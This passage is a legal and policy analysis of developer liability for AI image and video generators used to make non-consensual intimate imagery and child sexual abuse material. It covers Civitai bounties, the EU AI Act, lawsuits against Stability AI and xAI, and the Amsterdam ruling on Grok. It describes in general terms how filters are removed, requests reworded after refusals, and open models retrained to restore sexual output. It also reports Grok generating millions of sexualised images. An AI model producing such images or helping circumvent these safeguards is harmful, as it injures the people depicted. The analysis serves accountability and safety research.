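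Michelle Ding, a researcher at Brown University, told Decode that payment companies, app stores and search engines are better targets than individual apps, because the apps quickly reappear. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that mainstream search engines, app stores and social media lead users to nudify tools. Both points support laws like California's, which reach the businesses that keep a deepfake service running. They also argue against relying mainly on the original developer, who is further from the customer than those businesses are.

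Offenders do not always need an open model. The investigation began with a man in Assam whom police accuse of selling sexual images of a former girlfriend under an invented name. He paid for ordinary commercial image services, though he did not use all of them for explicit pictures. The investigators also acknowledge they left many leads unexplored, so they may have missed services built in other ways.

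### Paid requests on a model-sharing site

Civitai also ran a market where users posted public requests, which the site calls bounties, offering payment for models or pictures. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyses 4,847 bounties dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. The paper gives this period as 14 months, but the dates span more than 15.

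Most requests were for a small add-on that steers an existing model towards a particular person, style or act (2,984 requests, against 1,475 for finished images). An add-on can be copied and reused, so one payment may lead to many pictures. Sexual or otherwise adult material accounted for 48% of all requests, and for more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. The average payment for an adult request was about $6.

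The researchers found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were explicit, but that is probably an undercount because the AI model that sorted the requests refused to process the most explicit pictures, and the researchers had to rely on titles and descriptions for those. The study also shows only what people asked for, and a requester could later use an innocent-looking add-on to make sexual images.

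Civitai attached a notice to many deepfake requests that only non-sexual, non-commercial images of the person were allowed. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%). In August 2024 the site banned all requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

These findings matter legally because a site that displays a request for a model of a named actress can learn what the model is for. In the United States, Section 230 may still protect the site from liability for files that users upload. Its position is weaker if it runs the model for visitors, because it then makes the pictures itself. Civitai, which has such a service, told Decode that it forbids likenesses of real, identifiable people, sexual or not, and removes them when it finds them.

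### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. An app operator that sells a nudification service under its own brand fits this definition even if someone else trained and modified the model. Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt from much of the Act, but not from its bans on generators of NCII and CSAM.

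It is less clear whether the bans apply to someone who publishes only weights. The bans cover AI systems, and according to the Act's preamble a model is not a system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On that reading, neither the original developer nor a modifier who uploads only weights has supplied a system. The user in case D puts the system together himself, and the Act does not regulate private use, so nobody would have broken the ban.

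An authority could answer that developers often publish the weights with software that turns a typed request into a picture, and that this package is a system. It could also point out that the preamble's list of safeguards includes cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which are mainly the model developer's work. The second point is weaker, because many companies develop both the model and the finished service.

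Responsibility under the bans depends on whether the modifier offers the result as a system under his own name, however small his change was. Two other rules on modification do not settle the question. One applies only to high-risk systems and makes a person who substantially modifies such a system its provider. The other, in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, generally treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. A modification made on a personal computer would use far less.

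A hosting site is probably not a provider merely because it stores someone else's model. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator, explains that the bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A site that offers a modified model as its own generation service does at least one of these things.

### When removing a filter is a significant modification

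An original developer that did supply a complete system can still argue that the ban does not apply, because the prohibited material must be obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification". The Act does not specify whether a modification's significance depends on the effort it takes, how much of the software it changes or what the system can do afterwards.

Under the reading most favourable to the developer, whether an alteration is significant depends on its result. The system blocked sexual requests when the developer released it, and it fulfils them now only because someone altered it. A generator without a filter is a very different product from one with a filter, so the alteration was significant. The developer could add that any other reading would make it responsible indefinitely for what strangers do to its software.

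The reading against the developer depends on how little effort the modification takes. The word "significant" implies that some modifications do not excuse the developer, and switching off a separate filter is about the smallest modification possible. It leaves the model itself unchanged, and the model could already make the material. This is the better reading when a filter is easy to remove, because otherwise a developer could comply by attaching a safeguard that it expected users to remove.

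Alibaba's Wan is a harder case. Its developers reported removing inappropriate material from the training data, but according to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, other people retrained the model to make sexual videos. The retraining gave the model an ability it had largely lacked, which favours Alibaba. An authority that judges a modification by the effort it took might still consider this one minor if it required little data and an ordinary computer. Under that test, a developer's legal position could get worse as retraining becomes easier, even though its model has not changed.

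If a user downloads a version that someone else has already modified, an authority might argue that the material is available without modification, because the user does not need to change anything. But the user is running the modifier's system, and the original developer's release would still have to be altered to produce the same material.

### The claims against Stability AI

The July 2026 amended complaint in *Doe 1 v. X.AI* tests the original developer's responsibility under American law. Its claims against Stability AI concern the three Tennessee teenagers. According to Michigan Public, the complaint says the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The plaintiffs had already alleged that the app ran on xAI's model, so they may have to prove which company's model made which images.

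The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that its training data contained CSAM. The complaint relies on a 2023 Stanford study that found a large amount of explicit material, including CSAM, in the dataset behind the models, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. An automated program had collected the dataset from the internet without supervision. Version 1.0 came with a filter against such images, but the training data allegedly made it easier for others to build versions that bypassed the filter.

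The Stanford study is good evidence of what was in the data but much weaker evidence of what the company knew when it released the model in 2022, because the study came out a year later. The plaintiffs will need internal documents or earlier warnings to show what the company knew at the time.

The plaintiffs also have to connect the data to their injuries. Their lawyers say the companies knew that a model capable of making explicit deepfakes of adults would be equally capable of making CSAM. If so, Stable Diffusion might have produced the images of the teenagers even if the dataset had contained adult pornography but no CSAM.

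The allegation about later versions avoids this difficulty. Stability AI said in November 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2.0. Some users complained, and the plaintiffs say the company then weakened its safeguards to win them back. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the company chose profits over safety. If the company had a working safeguard and gave it up to please users, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence that a safer design was feasible.

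Public evidence supports part of this account. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared three generations of Stable Diffusion and found that filtering was associated with less sexual use, but noted that changes in model architecture or users' tastes may also have contributed. The technical report on the later model SDXL gave no details about sexual material in the model's training data, so it doesn't establish whether Stability AI deliberately removed a safeguard. The company's own records should show whether it did.

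Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority. The company said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and regularly worked with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. Stability AI does not appear to have obtained a ruling on the claims by early December 2026.

The company probably has a better causation argument than xAI, because the app's operator chose the model, decided what safeguards to add and served the user. American product law also generally protects the supplier of a sound component when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. But the supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The plaintiffs can argue that the model was defective on release because it could make CSAM and had only a removable filter to prevent this.

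The suit seeks damages and court-ordered safeguards on behalf of two nationwide classes, one suing each company. However, an order against Stability AI could affect only its future releases.

### Whether developers should have duties at release

One argument against holding the original developer liable is that it cannot supervise millions of strangers, and courts do not usually hold a toolmaker responsible for every alteration of its tool. Open weights also let university researchers examine a model directly and let small companies build products without renting access from a larger rival. If each release brought unlimited liability, only companies able to run their own closed services might remain in the market. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, advised against restricting open weights because there was not enough evidence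 to justify it, though its report was about much larger models than most image generators.

A single country's rules would also leave foreign models available. According to Decode, no major American company had released a video model that people could adapt in this way, and the nudification trade used a Chinese one.

These arguments are strong against holding a developer liable for everything that happens after release, but weaker against duties the developer can fulfil beforehand. A developer that will have no control over the model after release has more reason to be careful when releasing it.

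Cleaning the training data is the most obvious duty. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cite research in which careful selection of training data made models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. They add that not all developers filter for CSAM and that older, unfiltered models are still easy to find. Removing all nudity, unlike removing only CSAM, makes a model worse for legitimate users such as artists and medical illustrators, and users may prefer a rival's model. A legal duty on every developer would reduce that commercial disadvantage, though Wan shows that filtering does not stop people determined to modify a model.

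A developer could also test how easily others can undo its safeguards, since testing only the original model reveals little about how it will behave after people modify it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls for tests that include harmful retraining and notes that few developers have done them. Testing with CSAM would often be illegal, but a developer can use lawful adult material to measure how much work it takes to restore an ability it removed.

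Finally, a developer can release a model in stages, first as a hosted service, then to selected researchers and only later as a download. OpenAI published its text model GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months in 2019 while it watched for misuse. Staging lets a developer discover problems while it can still correct them, but it delays independent research and lets the developer choose who does it. After the last stage, the developer has no more control than if it had released everything at once.

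## What counts as reasonable safeguards

The developer of a downloadable model has to take nearly all of its precautions before release, but a developer that runs its model as a service can also act afterwards. Due diligence means finding and reducing risks before release, then looking for misuse and correcting failures for as long as the service runs.

No legislature has given developers a fixed list of precautions against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Courts and regulators have to judge what is reasonable from scattered codes, guidance and promises, and from evidence of how well a generator's safeguards work.

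### Taking measures and achieving a result

A law can require a developer either to take reasonable measures or to achieve a particular result. A doctor normally has the first kind of duty, which is to treat a patient competently, not to cure them. A roofer who guarantees a watertight roof has the second kind, so he has broken his promise if the roof leaks, however carefully he worked.

In case B, a developer with excellent safeguards would have fulfilled a duty to take reasonable measures but breached a duty to prevent the video, because the user eventually got it. Negligence law requires only reasonable measures. Minnesota's nudification ban comes close to requiring a result because it has no express defence for reasonable safeguards, and the EU AI Act falls in between. The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains both kinds of duty. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid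 request, but it only has to make reasonable efforts to find copies.

A duty of result is easier for victims to enforce than a duty to take measures, because the video itself proves the breach without the company's records. However, no developer has shown that it can offer realistic pictures of people and block every prohibited one. Therefore, under a duty of result, a company that keeps offering them in effect pays for each failure. A duty to take measures is fairer to careful companies, but it leads to disputes over which measures were enough.

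### Five sources and their legal force

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act is the only statute among the five sources. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through user feedback or adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The Act names one such framework, a 2024 profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The risks in that profile include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

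The Texas defence will rarely matter for video generators, because a company with the "sole intent" the Act requires for liability is unlikely to run a testing programme. The Act also excuses a company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, as in case B.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Providers can follow it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act, or they can show this in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In 2025, xAI signed the code's safety chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright.

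Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They must therefore take measures against these risks but need not eliminate them. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" and must keep assessing whether their mitigations work.

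The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it may not cover smaller video models. Its most detailed requirements concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, while CSAM and NCII appear only among the other risks a provider should consider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless suggests that the chapter may influence expectations worldwide "as a minimum standard of practice". An American judge could let a jury hear about the chapter as evidence of what careful companies do, but the jury would not have to apply it.

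NIST's guidance has no legal force of its own, but it is much more specific about sexual material. Its report on synthetic content covers filters for training data, requests and finished images, as well as digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, records of origin, and red teaming. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* describes these as emerging best practices that would also reduce other harms from synthetic content. A separate NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, recommends a process in which developers anticipate misuse, measure the risk, hold back a release until they can manage that risk, and respond to misuse after release.

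In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai adopted child safety by design principles written by Thorn, a child-safety charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit. xAI was not among the first companies to sign. The principles cover child sexual abuse material but not intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. They are voluntary, but a regulator could treat breaking a public promise to follow them as a deceptive practice. Baltimore makes a similar argument in its suit over xAI's Grok.

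The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Elon Musk and executives of five other companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the least relevant to sexual material. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord singles out the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

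The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. The White House statement calls the standards "minimum internal standards" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), which suggests that each company will write its own. If SpaceX's standards cover Grok's image tools, people who sue over Grok may want to see them, because American courts often accept a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care required.

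The table compares the five sources. A dash means that the source does not specifically mention the precaution.

| Precaution | EU code | NIST guidance | Texas Act | Child-safety principles | White House accord | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering, as one option | Filter out CSAM and NCII | – | Remove and report CSAM | – | 3 of 5 |
| Adversarial testing | Test safeguards against attack | Red teaming, within the law | One way to earn the defence | Regular stress tests, within the law | Outside check of controls, method left open | 4 of 5, and partly the accord |
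| Filters | One option | On requests and outputs | – | On requests and outputs | – | 3 of 5 |
| Identity | Access for vetted users, as one option | Restricted access, as one option | – | – | – | 2 of 5 |
| Monitoring | After release | After release | User feedback and internal review | Continuing detection | During training and deployment | 5 of 5 |
| Repair | Improve weak mitigations | Respond to misuse | 60 days to cure a violation after notice | Remove or correct harmful models | Fix the problems found | 5 of 5 |
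| Reporting | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Openness about misuse risks | Proof of the cure, to the attorney general | CSAM, to the authorities | Findings, to a board committee | 5 of 5, but to different bodies |

### How far the sources agree

All five sources include monitoring and repair and expect someone to check whether the safeguards work. A developer that never tests its generator, or that finds a failure and ignores it, would have trouble defending itself under any of them. The EU code, NIST and the child-safety principles also include filters and clean training data. A plaintiff could cite these three to argue that a careful developer uses both.

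The sources agree least on identity checks. These checks can help a developer keep a banned user from returning under another name. But they also take away the anonymity of users who have done nothing wrong, and someone with stolen credentials can pass them, as in case C.

None of the five clearly requires a developer to check that the person depicted has consented, although consent often determines whether a video of an adult is lawful. Sora 2's opt-in rule for real people's likenesses was one way to check for consent.

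None of these sources sets a minimum success rate either, so a developer whose filters stop 99% of prohibited requests can't tell from them whether that is enough. A due-diligence standard is therefore forming for what a developer must do, but not for how well its safeguards must perform. NIST and the child-safety principles give the most detail on sexual material but have the least legal force, while the Texas Act is binding but gives hardly any detail.

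### Measuring safeguards by testing

A developer can test its safeguards by submitting a known number of prohibited requests and counting how many succeed, as OpenAI did for Sora 2. OpenAI also counted the harmless videos that its safeguards blocked, which matters because a generator that refused everything would block every prohibited request. However, the company chooses the test requests, and real users may try things that its testers did not think of.

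The number of attempts also limits what a test can prove. If 300 independent attempts to get around the safeguards all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. Showing that fewer than one request in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 failed attempts with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to requests like the ones tested. A court should therefore be sceptical of a company that claims its generator cannot make NCII after trying a few dozen prompts.

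Safeguards are harder for outsiders to test because they don't have the company's logs, the company may suspend their accounts, and in most countries they cannot lawfully test for CSAM by trying to make it. But they can count what a generator publishes.

### The Grok image count

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. It classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the estimates for the full total as 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

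The sample is large enough that the estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images, and its plausible range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image affects these estimates more than chance does. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and reached a lower figure of at least 1.8 million over nine days. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand. Both estimates support the conclusion that Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale, but neither measures how many were illegal. Many of the bikini pictures fall outside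 the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a sexualised picture of a child is not always CSAM in law.

CCDH also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an AI model, to judge whether an image was realistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, according to Red Hot Cyber. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). If people checked only the images the model had flagged, they would have removed false alarms but not found the images it had missed.

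Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not analyse the original photographs or the users' prompts. CCDH therefore could not determine how many people had consented or were already wearing a bikini in the original. It also could not separate plain requests (case A) from requests that users had reworded after a refusal (case B).

Most importantly for a court, the study does not give the rate at which Grok's safeguards failed. Three million sexualised images would suggest that Grok had almost no safeguards if users made 3 million requests, but that its safeguards stopped 99% of requests if users made 300 million. The speed and openness of the trend make the first case much more plausible, but establishing the actual rate would require xAI's logs.

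The count is still good evidence of how well the company monitored Grok's output and fixed problems. Grok posted these images publicly from its own account, at about 190 a minute by CCDH's estimate, so the company could have noticed them without outside researchers. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample, or about 29 images, were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the study period ended. A company that takes due diligence seriously would have looked for those images first.

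### Later tests of Grok's restrictions

X tightened its rules in stages during January, and outsiders tested each change. After X announced that only paying users could edit images, The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription still could.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found that about half the images in its sample of Grok's posts on X from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, which the group took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards (*Grok Unleashed Updated*, 2026).

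That conclusion is reasonable, but better filters may not have caused the fall. Fewer people could use the tool after X limited it to subscribers, and some users may have lost interest or feared prosecution. A change in the share of sexualised images also doesn't show what proportion of prohibited requests succeeded.

The improvement did not extend to the whole service. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people using Grok's website or app could still make images far more explicit than those Grok's account on X would produce. In mid-January, The Guardian made short videos in which real, fully clothed women stripped down to bikinis, and posted them on X without any sign of moderation. A safeguard on one route to a generator has limited value if users can reach the same generator by another, so a court assessing due diligence should look at every way the public can use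 the model.

### The Amsterdam ruling

A Dutch court has had to decide whether Grok's restrictions were good enough. Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish subsidiary for an urgent order. All parties agreed that Grok should not undress people without their consent or generate CSAM, but they disagreed about whether the companies had done enough to prevent it.

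On 6 March 2026 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed either kind of material. The lawyers said the companies had strengthened the safeguards against CSAM on about 4 January and restricted images of real people in revealing clothing by 20 January. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man. The companies did not dispute that Grok had never checked whether he consented.

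The judge ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), she gave several reasons for doubting the safeguards:

- The companies called it impossible to make CSAM with Grok but also argued that no one could technically guarantee 100% compliance.
- They did not explain why the January measures seemed to cover Grok on X and its website but not the separate app.
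- They had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because the law prohibits it, so they could not be certain how Grok would respond.
- They reran Offlimits's prompts and Grok on X refused them, but this was not enough to remove the doubt.

The last point is sound, because a filter that fails occasionally will often refuse the same request on a second attempt, and the companies could have changed the filter in the meantime. However, Offlimits sent its examples only the day before the hearing, so the companies had little time to investigate. One video also proves that the filter can fail without showing how often it does.

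Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* says the central question was whether reasonable doubt remained about the companies' claim. In practice, once Offlimits had produced credible examples, the companies had to prove that their safeguards worked. That makes sense when one side has all the logs and test results, but a plaintiff seeking a similar order from an American court would normally have to prove much more herself.

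xAI made its usual argument that the user makes the image and Grok is only his tool. The judge answered that a court can order a company to stop something whether or not the company is liable for it. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images. She left open whether the companies are liable alongside the users, so the ruling does not establish that victims can claim damages.

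The order imposes a duty of result. xAI may not generate images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or produce CSAM in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if, as they claimed, Grok could not make such images. She might have ordered less if they had claimed only to take state-of-the-art precautions.

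The ban on undressing depends on where the person depicted lives, not where the user is. A lawyer for Offlimits told Tech Policy Press that it therefore applies everywhere. It also covers partial undressing, so it could reach bikini images that fall outside the AI Act's ban. The judge based the undressing ban on EU data-protection law, since Grok processes a real person's data when it alters their photograph. She based the CSAM part on Dutch tort law, because that material may show no real person.

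The part on CSAM rests on weaker evidence. Offlimits had submitted images of an invented girl whom it described as about 14, but the judge did not decide whether they were illegal. She banned xAI from making CSAM because doubt remained about its safeguards. xAI had no right to make CSAM anyway, but the ban exposes the company to large penalties without a finding that it had already broken the law.

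The European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, says the order against X lasts as long as users can still exploit Grok to make illicit content. The judgment's wording is narrower and requires X to withdraw Grok only while Grok actually breaches the ban. The difference matters in case B, since someone can probably exploit any generator eventually. The ruling is also provisional, and a court that hears the full case could decide differently. There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026.

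### What an extra safeguard is worth

An American jury would judge the adequacy of safeguards differently, by asking whether a further precaution would have been worth its cost. A hypothetical video generator shows what this test, known as the Hand formula, would require of a large service.

Safeguards that stop a high percentage of prohibited attempts can still leave many victims when the service is large. If users make 10,000 prohibited attempts a day and the safeguards stop 99% of them, the 100 that succeed each day add up to 36,500 prohibited outputs a year. At the 98.4% that OpenAI measured for Sora 2, the total would be 58,400.

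The developer could add a measure that costs $2 million a year and stops 90% of the remaining outputs. The calculation is:

1. The measure prevents 90% of 36,500 outputs, or 32,850 a year.
2. Dividing $2,000,000 by 32,850 gives about $61 for each output prevented.
3. If an average output does more than $61 of harm, the measure is worth its cost and leaving it out is negligent.

That is a low threshold. At $15 an hour, the five hours of unpaid time off work claimed in the January class action against xAI would come to $75 in lost wages, before any compensation for distress.

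The next measure is harder to justify. If it also costs $2 million and stops 90% of the remaining 3,650 outputs, it prevents 3,285 of them at about $609 each. That may still be worthwhile for sexual images of real people, but the cost per prevented output rises about tenfold with each such measure, so at some point a reasonable company may stop adding them.

Which safeguards are reasonable also depends on the company's size. A start-up that receives 100 prohibited attempts a day and also stops 99% of them lets through 365 outputs a year. The same $2 million measure would cost it about $6,100 for each output prevented. A small company therefore need not copy everything Google does, although inexpensive precautions, such as suspending a user after repeated refusals, may be reasonable for companies of any size.

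These calculations depend on figures that nobody knows well. Developers seldom publish how many prohibited requests they receive, and the harm from an output ranges from almost nothing, if the user deletes it immediately, to the loss of someone's career. Users also adapt, so a measure that stops 90% of prohibited outputs in January may stop only half by June. Some will turn to another generator. If half of the blocked users get an equivalent video elsewhere, the measure prevents only 16,425 outputs, at about $122 each.

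A more basic criticism is that the formula assigns a monetary value to abuse. This is particularly troubling for CSAM, which no business benefit can justify under criminal law. The formula is still useful when a safeguard is worth its cost even if the jury puts a low value on the harm, because the developer then has no good excuse for leaving it out.

### When industry custom is too low

Developers will point to what their competitors do. Industry custom is relevant evidence, because a precaution that most companies take is probably practical, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a storm sank barges off the American coast, and their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the tug owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an affordable precaution.

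The sexual deepfake trade shows why that rule is necessary. Most of the face-swapping apps in Indicator's report could make NCII, so a standard based on what such apps usually do would require almost nothing. Comparing Grok with OpenAI's and Google's generators sets a much higher standard. Because the choice of comparison can decide the case, a court should compare the defendant with companies that offer a similar tool to a similar public, including those that take safety seriously.

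Industry custom can also be stricter than reasonable care requires. A large developer might promote an expensive safeguard as the industry standard partly because smaller rivals can't afford it. The Hand formula partly guards against this, because it compares the cost of a precaution to the particular company with the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent.

### When checklists protect weak practice

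A written framework gives developers some certainty about what a regulator expects, which especially helps small ones. But a company can complete the paperwork without making its generator safer. X's annual risk reports under EU law, for example, never named Grok as a risk.

Outside audits reduce this danger only if the auditors are competent and independent. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise and still hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her objection is correct. It applies especially to sexual imagery, because an auditor could approve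 SpaceX's controls against cyberattacks without looking at Grok's image tools.

The legal effect of a framework matters as much as its content. If compliance bars a claim, a victim loses even when the company knew about a failure that the framework did not cover. American negligence law normally treats compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but lets a jury find that a reasonable company would have done more. That approach is better for generators because ways around safeguards change faster than any written framework.

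Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A similar law for AI video generators could require more than a written programme, limiting the defence to developers that publish their catch rates and false-block rates, let independent testers repeat the measurements, and fix reported failures by a deadline.

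### Counting the harmless videos that filters block

The same calculation should include the lawful videos that a safeguard blocks. If the $2 million measure also stops 500 harmless videos a day, each worth $5 to the user, its annual cost rises by $912,500, or from $61 to about $89 per prohibited output prevented. The measure is probably still justified at that cost. If it blocked 50,000 harmless videos a day, the cost would be more than $2,800 per prohibited output prevented, and a more selective filter might be the better choice.

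The harm a filter does also depends on whose videos it blocks. A user who wanted a beach scene can often reword the request easily, but a charity that cannot make a film about breast examination may lose something more important.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by checking consent instead of banning all nudity. A generator could let an adult create nude images of herself after she proved her identity and agreed to the use, but refuse uploads of anyone else. This would block fewer lawful images, but the company would have to store sensitive records about its users, and a leak could expose them to the same humiliation the safeguard was meant to prevent.
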